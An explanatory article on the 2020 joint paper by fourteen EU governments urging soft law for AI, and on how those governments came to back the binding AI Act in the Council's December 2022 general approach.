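# The 2020 paper by fourteen EU governments on soft law for AI, and what its signatories did next

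## What the fourteen governments asked for in October 2020

In October 2020, politicians from Denmark and 13 other EU member states set out what sort of AI rules they wanted in a joint text, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. It is labelled a position paper in its heading, but others have called it a non-paper, the Brussels word for an informal document outside the legislative procedure. Half a year later, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act is binding in all 27 member states, and its main requirements apply to uses of AI that could seriously harm people.

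The paper is a few pages long and has no legal force. People still cite it because the press presented it as a plea for "soft law", meaning codes of conduct, voluntary labels and self-regulation, and because all fourteen governments then backed the member states' common position on a binding AI Act in December 2022. That looks like a reversal, but whether it was one depends largely on what the ministers had written in 2020.

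Denmark led the effort. Most of the signatories held economic, trade or digital portfolios, and none signed as a justice minister. This may help explain why the text contains more about companies and markets than about people subject to automated decisions. The last column of the table shows which states had already signed a shorter declaration in June 2020.

| State | Signatory | Office | June declaration |
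|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Simon Kollerup | Minister of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs | Yes |
| Belgium | Philippe de Backer | Minister of the Digital Agenda, Telecommunication, Post and Privacy | Yes |
| Czech Republic | Karel Havlíček | Deputy Prime Minister | Yes |
| Finland | Mika Lintilä | Minister of Economic Affairs | Yes |
| France | Cédric O | Secretary of State for digital transition and electronic communications | No |
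| Estonia | Raul Siem | Minister of Foreign Trade and Information Technology | Yes |
| Ireland | Robert Troy | Minister of State for Trade Promotion, Digital and Company Regulation | Yes |
| Latvia | Juris Pūce | Minister for Environmental Protection and Regional Development | No |
| Luxembourg | Xavier Bettel | Prime Minister and Minister for Communication and Media | Yes |
| Netherlands | Mona Keijzer | State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy | Yes |
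| Poland | Marek Zagórski | Minister of Digital Affairs | Yes |
| Portugal | André Aragão de Azevedo | Secretary of State for the Digital Transition | No |
| Spain | Carme Artigas Brugal | Secretary of Digitization and Artificial Intelligence | No |
| Sweden | Krister Nilsson | State Secretary for Foreign Trade and Nordic Affairs | Yes |

Fourteen signatures matter because of how the EU makes law. The Commission drafts a proposal, then the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, have to agree on the text. Each state holding the six-month Council presidency chairs the work and writes the compromise drafts. The states' ambassadors go through those drafts in a committee called Coreper before ministers settle the Council's opening position, known as a general approach. A law of this kind needs a qualified majority in the Council, which is at least 15 of the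 27 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states can block it if together they hold more than 35 per cent of the population.

The ten states that signed in June had about a quarter of the EU's population in 2020. France, Spain, Portugal and Latvia brought the share to a little over half. The fourteen could therefore have blocked an AI law if they had stayed united, but they could not have passed one by themselves.

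### Where the paper came from

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a type of consultation document that often precedes a legislative proposal. It sketched a horizontal regulation, meaning one law for AI across all sectors, with binding rules only for "high-risk" AI. Makers and users of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. The systems would also need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements.

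The Commission proposed that an application would count as high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Second, its use within that sector had to be likely to create significant risk. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, which belongs to a listed sector but would not meet the second condition, because a scheduling fault would not normally harm anyone badly enough to justify legislation. A few uses, including recruitment and remote biometric identification (such as recognising people's faces at a distance), would count as high-risk in any sector.

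For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary label that companies could earn by meeting published criteria. So the idea most closely associated with the fourteen was already in the Commission's document, alongside binding rules. Burri's *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* describes the conventional view of international law, in which soft norms offer guidance and are technically not binding. A company that ignores a code of conduct may lose customers, while one that breaks a regulation can face a fine or a ban on its product.

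The Danish government set out its position early, in *Grund- og nærhedsnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg*, a memo of 17 March 2020 to the Danish parliament's Europe committee. The government agreed with the Commission that a European legislative framework should address serious risks from AI, and it supported the voluntary label for all AI below the high-risk threshold. It expected that other governments would probably like the White Paper in general but might divide over legislation, since the Commission had gone further than any text the Council had so far agreed. On 18 June the foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod (2020), sent the same committee the government's formal reply to the consultation with a one-page cover note, *Høringssvar til hvidbogen om kunstig intelligens*.

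Four days later, the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced member states, issued the declaration *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020). In it, ten governments announced that they would look for a joint position with other member states. They asked for a single market for AI, a risk-based approach and a "clear, operable and futureproof framework". Much of this wording returned in October, when the ministers used the firmer phrase "proportionate, operable and futureproof regulatory framework". The June declaration does not mention soft law, self-regulation or labelling. The group added these between June and October, while it was growing from ten governments to fourteen.

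At the European Council meeting of 1 and 2 October, the leaders of all 27 member states had also invited the Commission to provide "a clear, objective definition of high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems" (European Council, 2020). Their request presupposed that some systems would be classed as high-risk. It left open how large that class should be, and the fourteen governments had firm views on its size.

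### The demands

The ministers wanted a single European market for AI, without different rules in each country. A company that builds a medical tool in Tallinn should be able to sell it in Lisbon without having to meet a different set of rules. If it cannot, it will stay small while American and Chinese rivals grow. The instruments they named were harmonisation, where every state applies the same rules, and mutual recognition, where each state admits what another has approved. They added that a single framework would help public authorities in different countries work together.

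This demand is hard to reconcile with a preference for soft law. A voluntary code cannot stop a national parliament from passing its own AI law, and the Commission had already warned that several member states were exploring such laws. The obvious remedy for fragmentation is a European law that binds everyone. The fourteen governments seem to have recognised this, because they used the words "regulatory framework" twice in this part of the paper.

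The ministers then asked for evidence before new rules. Many existing laws already applied to AI, including those on data protection and product safety, and the ministers wanted a careful review of how far these laws reached. Research, experiments and pilot projects could show where they fell short. There is a decent case for this approach, since a rule written against an imagined harm burdens every developer at once and may miss the harm that appears later. But the paper sets no timetable and no standard for how much evidence is enough, so a government that wanted to delay legislation could always have asked for another pilot.

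The ministers accepted new law where existing legislation did not tackle risks to individuals or society. They wrote that "we need to" address such risks through "a risk-based legislative framework protecting existing public values and fundamental rights". This is fairly strong language for a text with a reputation for opposing regulation.

The fourteen governments disagreed most sharply with the Commission over how to decide which AI is high-risk. They argued that a test based only on sector and use would put too much AI in that category and tie the classification to the technology as it stood in 2020. They wanted an "objective methodology" that also took account of how severe and how likely the harm was. For example, software that suggests diagnoses in a hospital meets both parts of the Commission's test, because healthcare is a listed sector and a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient.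 Under the governments' approach, the assessment would also cover how often the software errs and what happens when it does, so a reliable tool whose errors have modest consequences might not count as high-risk.

The same method, assessing impact and probability, could also bring in dangerous uses in sectors that an exhaustive list had left out. The ministers said they wanted to characterise risks as new sectors and applications arose. This approach is less predictable for a company than a list, because the company has to carry out a risk assessment and may get it wrong. The paper has no formula for weighing a rare disaster against a frequent nuisance, and it does not settle who would make the assessment. The ministers did call for practical guidance to reduce legal uncertainty, especially for small and medium-sized firms.

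The governments were less open-minded about the result. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule", so that the law would manage serious risks without disturbing the rest of the field. This is defensible as a prediction, since most AI in use is probably harmless enough, but it is an odd instruction to give whoever designs the test, because an objective method should identify however many high-risk systems there are. Rights groups took up the point within weeks.

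The ministers also insisted that new requirements must not overlap with existing ones, because they saw no sense in making a company prove the same thing twice. All AI, high-risk or not, would still have to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other existing laws.

The governments' last request was for a common European label for AI products. They argued that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and that buyers usually cannot tell whether an AI product is secure or fair. A label would show citizens, businesses and public authorities which products are. It would also give companies a commercial reason to go "beyond the letter of the law", and European firms, having started first, could market themselves abroad as the trustworthy choice "in times of digital scandals and increasing data collection".

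All of this depends on customers caring enough to choose by the label, and the joint paper contains no evidence that they do. In its reply to the White Paper, the Danish Government had cited a 2019 Danish study in which over 80 per cent of citizens said they would avoid shops they suspected of handling their data irresponsibly, and 65 per cent said a labelling scheme would influence their choice. But people who tell a survey that they care about their data do not always shop accordingly. Danish organisations were also divided. According to the Danish Government's March memo, the Danish Chamber of Commerce backed voluntary labelling but saw no need for a mark specific to AI, while the consumer council Forbrugerrådet Tænk thought that AI needed regulation ahead of voluntary labels.

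### Soft law as a supplement to what?

The sentence that made the paper famous is in its final part. To avoid "burdensome barriers and requirements", the ministers wrote, Europe should rely on "soft law solutions", including self-regulation and voluntary labels, together with robust standardisation, "as a supplement to existing legislation". They had accepted new legislation a few paragraphs earlier, but here they described soft law as an addition to existing laws.

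These passages can be read in two ways. In the first, the paper describes layers, in which existing law covers all AI, a new law covers the few serious risks that existing law misses, and soft law encourages good behaviour in the large remainder. This is close to the White Paper, with a narrower high-risk class. In the second, the paper describes a sequence, in which governments try soft law first, learn from it, and legislate only if it is insufficient. The ministers' statement that soft law "can allow us to learn from the technology" supports the second reading, as does their insistence on evidence.

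The layered reading fits more of the text. The ministers opened by welcoming the Commission's intention to propose a European framework. They discussed a certification procedure as part of that framework and worried about whether there would be enough capacity to run it, which would be an odd concern if nobody had to be certified. The dispute over the size of the high-risk category also makes little sense unless being in the category has consequences. But the text allows the sequential reading too. It doesn't list what high-risk systems would have to do, and the fourteen didn't limit their label to AI below the high-risk line, as the Commission had. The paper may have attracted fourteen signatories because governments that wanted very little binding law and those that wanted a fair amount could both sign it in good conscience.

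Denmark had already said it wanted the layered model, which the annex to its government's reply follows in detail. High-risk systems would have to keep records of their training data and of the techniques used to build them. They would also need human oversight. In medicine, for example, a doctor would have the final say over diagnosis and treatment. Notified bodies, organisations that a member state designates to test products against EU rules, would carry out the conformity assessments. A significantly modified system would need a new certificate. Denmark opposed exempting small firms, arguing that buyers would demand a full certificate anyway and go elsewhere if a small supplier had none. It proposed giving small firms priority at the notified bodies instead.

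The label came after all this, under a heading that limited it to AI "outside the high-risk category". Even there, the Danish scheme's criteria would be legally binding on any company that chose to apply and received the label. Denmark, which led the joint paper, also had a product of its own to promote. It already had a prototype of a data ethics seal, which sorted companies into four groups by the complexity of their organisation and their data and set stricter criteria for some groups. A privately run Danish label for IT security and data ethics was due to start by the end of 2020.

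Denmark still had reservations about regulation. Its government wanted statistical models left out of the definition of AI, doubted that requiring people to be told they were dealing with a machine would help them much, and was wary of the Commission's plan to treat some uses as high-risk in every sector. In the covering letter to its reply, the government said it would form a position on specific laws once the Commission presented them.

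The Danish reply in June was more favourable to the two-part test, though, than the joint paper that followed in October. The Danish Government called the combination of sector and use "a good starting point" because an exhaustive list of sectors could give companies predictability. It asked for a short list, more weight on an application's end purpose, and a built-in risk assessment that included the probability of harm. Denmark offered these points as refinements of the Commission's test, but the joint paper presented them as an objection to it. Perhaps one of the newcomers pushed for this, or perhaps the Danish Government had changed its mind; the documents do not show why. The June reply committed only Denmark, so the other thirteen governments' signatures on the joint paper are not evidence that they supported its notified bodies and legally binding labels.

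### How the press read it

The first news reports included hardly any of this. *Politico* broke the story on 8 October. According to AI-Regulation.com's summary of that story, the fourteen had asked the Commission not to over-regulate and preferred that AI "be governed mostly by existing rules" or by flexible soft-law instruments. A day later, Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* quoted the passage on learning from the technology and noted a possible conflict with Germany, which then held the Council presidency. IAPP (2020), the news service of an association of privacy professionals, reported that a coalition of 14 states was urging a "soft law approach".

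Research Professional News' *Research can be used to assess shortcomings, ministers say* instead quotes the call for an evidence-based approach. Like the other three summaries, it omits the ministers' acceptance of a new legislative framework, which comes two sentences later in the paper.

The journalists' emphasis on soft law came from the paper itself. "Soft law" occurs three times in it and "legislative framework" once, and the label is the only instrument that the ministers described at any length. A quick reading would leave much the same impression, and campaigners shared it. In *Attention EU regulators*, Chander and Jakubowska wrote of a "strong anti-regulation position". But preferring soft law where possible is different from wanting no AI law, and the summaries made it hard to tell which position the fourteen governments held.

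In autumn 2020, IAPP quoted Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, as saying he did not think "we should create a special law" for AI, since the GDPR already dealt with most of the privacy questions. The head of Portugal's data protection authority agreed with him. The fourteen governments' joint paper does not go as far as rejecting a special law.

Later in October, the German presidency issued conclusions on AI and fundamental rights. Wired-Gov's *Artificial intelligence* reported that 26 delegations supported the text or did not object to it, so at least thirteen of the fourteen governments let it through. The conclusions were not binding, however, and agreeing to them committed a government to much less than agreeing to a regulation would.

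## The case for binding rules and the Commission's choice of law

Germany did not sign the joint paper. In its reply to the White Paper, the German government had supported a European legal framework for AI and asked the Commission to widen it. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) reported the reply on 1 July, the week Germany took over the Council presidency.

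Germany doubted that existing law was enough for everything below the White Paper's high-risk threshold, and asked for more than two levels of risk. It also thought the Commission's two-part test would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors, and saw the Commission's own exceptions to the test as a reason to rethink it. The German consumer federation vzbv (2020) had made a similar complaint that the test might leave out, for example, insurance, discrimination in online shops and digital assistants.

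For high-risk systems, Germany wanted a register, compulsory accident reporting and a high mandatory standard of IT security. The White Paper had proposed that developers keep their training data in certain justified cases and for a limited time. Germany asked which cases and for how long. It called such records indispensable in law enforcement, where someone may later need to trace a biased or mistaken decision. It also asked the Commission to specify what kind of human oversight each situation required, and wanted a person to be able to override a system at any time.

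Germany's position partly resembled what the fourteen governments wrote in October. It too wanted to grade AI by how severe and how likely the harm was, and to leave harmless applications alone. It even welcomed a voluntary label for low-risk AI, provided that the label expired unless renewed and that companies faced sanctions for misusing it. But the fourteen thought the Commission's test would cover too much AI, while Germany thought it would cover too little.

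Chander and Jakubowska, of the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), replied to the fourteen governments on 21 October in a piece written with Access Now, another digital rights organisation. They agreed that the method for assessing risk should be objective, but not that it should aim to keep the high-risk class small. They argued that the purpose of identifying risks is to protect people's rights, not to make life easier for companies. They wanted whoever develops or deploys a system to show, in a mandatory human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate those rights. This duty would cover all AI, public and private, and the people affected could read the assessment and contest it. They also wanted to ban some systems outright, and their programme as a whole was much larger than Germany's.

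### Where the two sides disagree

Companies with something to hide are the least likely to apply for a voluntary label, so the label does most good if it also influences companies that never apply. The fourteen governments relied on competition for this, expecting customers to prefer labelled products and other firms to have to catch up. This may work when the buyer is the person at risk. It works less well for recruitment software, because the employer buys the tool and the applicant suffers from its mistakes. Chander and Jakubowska doubted that companies would become trustworthy without some of the "barriers and requirements" that the fourteen wanted to avoid. The governments' remaining answer is that existing law applies to everyone and new law can fill the gaps, which rather concedes the need for binding rules where risks are serious.

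Existing law helps people only if they can prove that someone has broken it, and Chander and Jakubowska argued that this is often extremely hard. They gave the example of someone who stays away from a protest because the city is running live facial recognition, and who would struggle to quantify the loss of freedom. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a more ordinary case, in which a rejected job applicant struggles to prove unfair treatment because nobody can determine why a system reached its result.

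The joint paper does not discuss this problem, and its preference for evidence before legislation may make it worse, because a harm that nobody can prove will not appear in the evidence. The Danish Government had at least addressed compensation in June. It said that people harmed by AI needed the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, and it was open to changing liability rules. Germany gave the rights groups only limited support on this point. It suggested that an AI law might include rules on the burden of proof, but in product liability it wanted to keep the existing burden unless practical difficulties had clearly emerged.

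The fourteen governments had a stronger case when they warned that early rules could deter useful products. Chivot (2020), in *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea That Would Hinder*, used this argument against the German position, saying that it makes no sense to give a dating app the same scrutiny as a credit scoring tool. Checks before sale take time and money, which small firms can least spare, and some companies may decide to launch elsewhere. Chivot overstated what Germany wanted, since the German reply exempted AI with no potential for harm. Chivot also thought that the Commission's own conformity assessments were unnecessary, a position the fourteen had not taken.

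But neither Chivot nor the fourteen governments estimated how many products would be lost, and distrust also deters buyers. Denmark and the 13 other signatories had themselves called trust "a prerequisite for the uptake of the technology". The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its draft law, gives the example of hospitals that were slow to adopt scan-based diagnosis of COVID-19 during the pandemic because they were reluctant to use uncertified technology.

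The problem of proof and the weakness of labels are both reasons for binding rules where AI can do serious damage. The cost argument is a good reason not to extend those rules to dating apps. The Commission took roughly this position.

### The Commission's options

The Commission compared five options with a baseline in which the EU passed no general AI law. The baseline already included some soft law, because the EU would have kept encouraging industry to write and follow its own codes. The table gives the Commission's maximum estimates of the total cost by 2025.

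| Option | What the EU would do | Compliance and administration | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set up a voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | None |
| 2 | Regulate particular uses, sector by sector | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Bind high-risk AI in every sector | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | Do the same, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | As option 3, and up to €3 billion if other firms join in | Slightly above €100 million |
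| 4 | Bind all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

To calculate these totals, the Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. It put the cost of meeting the requirements on data, documentation and information at about €10,000. Companies do some of this work anyway, so the Commission reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000, which it treated as roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the development cost. It applied that percentage to a high forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, which gives about €3 billion if every system has to comply. It then assumed that only 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk.

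A check by an outside body would add €3,000 to €7,500 for each system that needed one. Human oversight, where required, would cost the organisation using a system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which is not included in the table.

The weakest part of the cost estimate is the assumption that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. Nobody could have measured that share, because the list of high-risk uses did not yet exist. The European Commission reasoned that high-risk AI would be exceptional and picked a range to match. The low cost of option 3 therefore depends on the same expectation that the fourteen governments had wanted to build into the law. If a third of all systems had ended up on the list, compliance would have cost about €1 billion.

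The average also doesn't show the effect on small firms. The Commission estimated the yearly value added of a business with fewer than ten employees at €69,000, so complying for a single high-risk system would take about a tenth of it. It planned to offer free advice and testing facilities, but admitted that these would not eliminate the cost and left open whether some small firms would stay out of certain markets. Chivot's worry was therefore reasonable for small companies making high-risk products, though most small companies would not make any.

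The Commission offers less quantitative evidence of benefits. In a footnote, it cites an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI and related technologies could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The estimate compares one European framework with a patchwork of national measures, so it supports acting together but cannot show whether a binding law would do better than a label.

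### Why the label lost

The label in option 1 was stricter than the phrase "soft law" suggests. An EU law would have set criteria for data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Companies would have assessed themselves, and national authorities would have checked them. A company that falsely claimed the label could have lost it or paid a fine. Denmark had asked for much the same in June.

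The Commission accepted that a voluntary label would be cheap, since companies would apply only if they expected to gain. But it judged the label no better than the baseline at protecting safety and rights, providing legal certainty or improving enforcement. Makers of high-risk systems might not apply. The label might become so common that everyone had to meet its standard, but the Commission thought this was "by no means certain". Companies that did apply would still not know how existing law treated their products.

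The label did slightly better than the baseline on the single market, because buyers could recognise it in any country. But the Commission saw a risk that governments dissatisfied with a voluntary scheme would pass their own laws, which would defeat the fourteen signatories' aim of a single market.

Option 2 would have let each law fit its sector closely, but it would have been slow, left gaps between the laws and produced different definitions of AI. Option 4 came nearest to the rights groups' demand for duties on all AI, and the Commission agreed that it would protect people best. But the Commission rejected it as disproportionate, because most of the extra cost would come from regulating harmless systems, which would add little protection.

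That left option 3, to which the Commission added codes of conduct because risk varies by degree. A company whose product falls just below the high-risk threshold could use a code to show that it follows similar standards. The codes would not need EU approval, but a company that signed one and then broke it could face action for an unfair commercial practice.

The ratings are not independent evidence, because they were the Commission's own judgements and it had already sketched a binding law in its White Paper. In the consultation, though, only 16 per cent of small and medium-sized firms thought current law was sufficient, while 40 per cent saw a need for new legislation and another 37 per cent saw gaps in the existing rules.

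### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on the same day as the impact assessment. *Regulating artificial intelligence in the EU* (Lilkov, 2021) describes the proposal as a pyramid of four levels. The top level bans practices such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The second level, high-risk AI, covers safety components in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices, along with other listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. The third level covers systems such as chatbots, whose makers must ensure people know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth level covers all other AI, whose makers have no new duties but can adopt codes of conduct.

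The makers of high-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, good data, technical documentation, records and human oversight. The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Small firms could test products under an authority's supervision in regulatory sandboxes.

The fourteen governments had asked for much of this. One law would cover the whole EU, and the European Commission said it would class systems by their purpose and by the severity and probability of harm. The Commission could also add new uses to the list within areas that the law defined in advance. For AI inside regulated products, the new requirements would form part of checks that manufacturers already had to pass, which partly met the fourteen's demand that requirements should not overlap. The Commission was more lenient than Denmark in letting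 the makers of most listed systems assess themselves, since Denmark had wanted notified bodies to do the checking.

The proposal left other wishes unmet, including the one for a common European label. Legislators would consider the severity and probability of harm when drawing up the high-risk list, but a company could not get its recruitment tool exempted by showing that it was unusually reliable. The definition of AI included statistical methods, which Denmark had wanted to leave out, and the proposal required chatbots to be disclosed, a duty whose value Denmark had doubted. Still, the overall design was close to what a government would have wanted if it had signed the joint paper expecting a narrow law with voluntary measures around it.

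### A voluntary label in practice

Denmark went ahead with its own label, the D-seal (*D-mærket* in Danish). Invest in Denmark's *Denmark is launching new labelling program for IT-security* lists the founders as the Confederation of Danish Industry, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, the small-business association SMEdenmark and the Danish Consumer Council. The consumer council had wanted regulation first, but evidently saw some use in a label.

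The seal covers both IT security and responsible use of data. The number of criteria depends on a company's size, its business model, how it uses data and IT, and its effect on people, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A small shop therefore has to meet fewer criteria than a company that handles sensitive data on a large scale. The fourteen governments wanted a mark that would show buyers which AI applications to trust. The seal certifies companies instead, so it is only a partial test of their idea.

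Denmark's seal for IT security and responsible data use launched later than planned. The Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' October 2019 announcement, *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way*, gave the first half of 2020 as the expected launch date. The Danish account in the OECD's *Denmark* moved this to the second half of the year, and the seal appeared in 2021. Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech* put the cost at 18 million Danish kroner and reported that more than 50 companies were going through certification at the launch.

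That is the latest available count of applicants, some of whom may have failed or dropped out. The scheme was still active in 2026, when the security firm SecureFirst explained it to potential applicants in *What is the D-mark?* Fifty applicants is a respectable start for a new quality mark with support from government, business and consumer groups, but nearly every company in Denmark remained outside the scheme, with no duty to meet any of its criteria.

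## How the fourteen came to accept the Council text of December 2022

The member states worked on the Commission's proposal for about nineteen months, and three of the four governments that chaired the work had signed the joint paper of 2020. Portugal held the first meetings and workshops between April and June 2021. Slovenia, the only chair that had not signed, drafted a partial compromise in November 2021 on scope, definitions, bans and the high-risk list. France redrafted the rest and presented a full text on 17 June 2022, and the Czech Republic then produced four more versions. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that sent the last version to ministers, the ambassadors in Coreper agreed unanimously on 18 November to submit that version unchanged. Ministers adopted it as their general approach on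 6 December and gave its objectives and approach "unanimous support", according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022).

Germany, which had wanted stricter rules than the fourteen in 2020, also supported the text. But in a statement that the Council of the EU (2022) attached to the note, it said it saw "some need for improvements". The statement does not list them but refers to German comments of 8 November.

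The signatories had been much harder to please a year earlier. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a table of governments' written comments on the first 29 articles of the proposal, due by 26 October 2021. All fourteen signatories except Ireland and Luxembourg contributed. Their comments were provisional. Finland had no official position yet, and the Dutch government had resigned and was waiting for a successor. The Council also deleted some passages before it released the table, so a government's silence on a point proves little.

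### One law for AI, or none

Denmark supported a horizontal framework because it could create a genuine single market. It also reused the joint paper's title, writing that innovation and trustworthiness should be "two sides of the same coin". Finland supported a common European approach and grading duties by risk, while stressing self-regulation and sharing good practice. Belgium saw advantages in a single law but wanted to test the draft first with the companies and authorities that would have to apply it.

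The Czech Republic still doubted that the EU needed such a law. It thought the Commission had not shown that separate laws for each sector would fall short, and it asked for real cases in which high-risk AI had caused harm that existing law did not cover. Unless the Commission could prove its case "beyond any doubt", the Czech government wanted to delete the whole part on high-risk AI, which held most of the proposal's binding content. This was an extreme version of the joint paper's demand for evidence, and hardly any law could meet it.

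Sweden argued that employers and public authorities are responsible for what they do, whether or not they use AI. If existing laws have gaps, it wrote, legislators should fill them instead of regulating one technology, and they should specify what is illegal instead of prescribing how companies organise their work. The argument has some merit, since discrimination is just as bad when a person does it. But discrimination still has to be proved, and the records that Sweden found burdensome are often the only evidence.

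The 2022 text kept one law for all sectors. It also stopped member states from adding their own restrictions on AI unless the regulation allowed them, which provided the single market that the joint paper had called for. Some signatories had become less keen on this when it affected their own powers. Poland wanted to keep the right to restrict types of AI on matters the law did not cover, and Finland wanted to regulate its public authorities' use of AI in areas outside the high-risk list. Nine of the twelve asked for an explicit exemption for national security. They got it, along with exemptions for defence and for research and development, and people who use AI privately were exempted from most of their duties.

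As holder of the Council presidency, the Czech government spent the second half of 2022 drafting a horizontal law that it had doubted in 2021. Its position may have shifted without anyone changing their mind, either because a presidency has to broker a deal that others can accept or because a new government had taken office in December 2021.

### The definition of AI

The Commission had defined AI as software that uses any technique on a list and can produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods (software that reasons from stored facts and rules), and statistical methods. Nine of the twelve signatories thought this definition too broad. Estonia complained that it included "much that is considered just IT". Belgium pointed out that randomised medical trials rely on statistics, though few people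 would call them AI. Portugal found the definition circular because it explained AI with a list of AI techniques.

The governments disagreed about how to fix the definition of AI. Denmark wanted it to require some autonomy and to exclude software that only carries out fixed rules. France was willing to drop logic- and knowledge-based methods, at least for products that already had their own safety laws. The Czech Republic and Portugal preferred the definition by the Commission's expert group on AI. Spain wanted to add a category for techniques such as negotiation between systems, although it also wanted to exclude ordinary software.

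The final text covers machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and drops statistical methods as a separate category. The Czech Republic and Poland had asked for this in their 2021 comments, and Denmark had complained that the proposal covered common statistical systems. The change removes a good deal of routine software from the law based on its technique, not its risk. An applicant rejected by a crude statistical score is no better off than one rejected by a neural network. In their joint paper, the fourteen had asked for a law based on risk, and narrowing the definition is a rather imprecise way to achieve that.

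The governments also wanted more control over later changes. The Commission had proposed to update the list by delegated act, which meant it could change the list itself unless the Council or Parliament objected. Denmark doubted that something as basic as the definition could be changed this way. The 2022 text removes the list and the power to amend it. The Commission can still specify the techniques in implementing acts, but a committee of member-state representatives has to examine them first.

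### What counts as high-risk

Denmark wanted AI systems on the high-risk list to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk of serious harm or rights violations that would be difficult to reverse. France proposed a similar condition. Poland feared that even the simplest recruitment programs would count as high-risk, and compared the proposed rules to the "Red Flag Act", a Victorian British law that required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles to warn other road users.

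Portugal wanted to go further than the Commission by adding healthcare software that supports diagnosis, monitors vital signs or draws up treatment plans. It also wanted to cover software that tells police where to patrol, since biased crime records can lead them to patrol the same neighbourhoods repeatedly. It asked for transparency rules on automated decisions about credit, social benefits and insurance. Portugal and Spain both wanted the Commission to be able to add uses outside the eight areas on the list. That followed from the joint paper's objection to an exhaustive list of sectors, but it could have enlarged a class that the fourteen wanted to keep small.

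The signatories also disagreed about facial recognition by police. Belgium favoured a broader ban on real-time recognition of people in public places, but was open to specific exceptions for the police. The Czech Republic wanted to allow it at airports and other sensitive sites, and Sweden near customs areas.

The Council of the EU removed three uses from the high-risk list in 2022:

- the detection of deepfakes by law enforcement
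- crime analytics, meaning software that searches large sets of data for hidden patterns
- the verification of travel documents

The Council text removed three uses from the list of high-risk AI and added two: critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance. Belgium had questioned the listing of all three deleted uses, and Austria, which had not signed the joint paper, had asked for insurance to be included. The deletions all benefit police or border authorities, while the additions mostly affect businesses. The joint paper dealt mainly with businesses, so its signatories gained less from the changes to the list than the number of deletions suggests.

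The fourteen gained more from a new filter, under which a listed use no longer counts as high-risk if the system's output is "purely accessory" to the action or decision. Denmark had complained in 2021 that software that sorts a benefits office's emails by priority might be high-risk under the Commission's wording. With the filter, that software would probably not count as high-risk, but software that works out whether someone qualifies for the benefit still would.

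This filter is the closest the text comes to the finer test of risk that the fourteen had wanted in their joint paper, but it measures something different. They had wanted the test to include how likely harm was, which could have helped a tool that rarely makes mistakes. The filter is based on how much the output matters to the decision, so a very reliable tool remains high-risk if people depend on what it produces.

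The text also lets the Commission delete uses from the list, subject to safeguards for fundamental rights. The Czech Republic, Denmark and Sweden had asked for this, since a list that can only grow will eventually include uses that nobody worries about.

The Council made other parts of the proposal stricter. It extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to private companies. It also widened the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable groups to cover people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation.

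### Costs, overlap and general-purpose AI

Estonia went through the required technical documentation item by item, asking why a maker should have to describe the hardware, list software versions or supply photographs of the product. Denmark thought the task of describing every way a system could interact with other software might never end. The Netherlands wanted checklists and other practical help for small firms, and Sweden wanted the requirements to vary with the type of company and industry.

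In May 2022 the Danish government put a proposed negotiating mandate before its parliament, *Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg* (2022). The government wanted compliance costs in proportion to the benefits, no double regulation of personal data, and standards and guidance ready before the law applied. But it also supported a European legal framework, conformity assessments before sale, effective penalties, including fines, and European supervision of large or cross-border cases. These positions make it unlikely that the government hoped to rely on voluntary measures alone.

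The Council addressed many of the complaints about cost. It made the requirements on data quality and documentation easier to satisfy, especially for small and medium-sized firms. It clarified how the law fits with data protection and financial services rules, and told the Commission to publish guidance. Small firms and start-ups got lower caps on fines and a few limited exemptions. Companies also got more freedom to test AI in real conditions, in some cases without an authority's direct supervision.

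The core of the law stayed binding. Makers of high-risk AI would still face the same kinds of duties as in the 2021 proposal, including the conformity assessment, and authorities could still inspect products and impose fines. Some public bodies that use high-risk systems would now have to register in an EU database, and anyone who suspected a breach could complain to a market surveillance authority.

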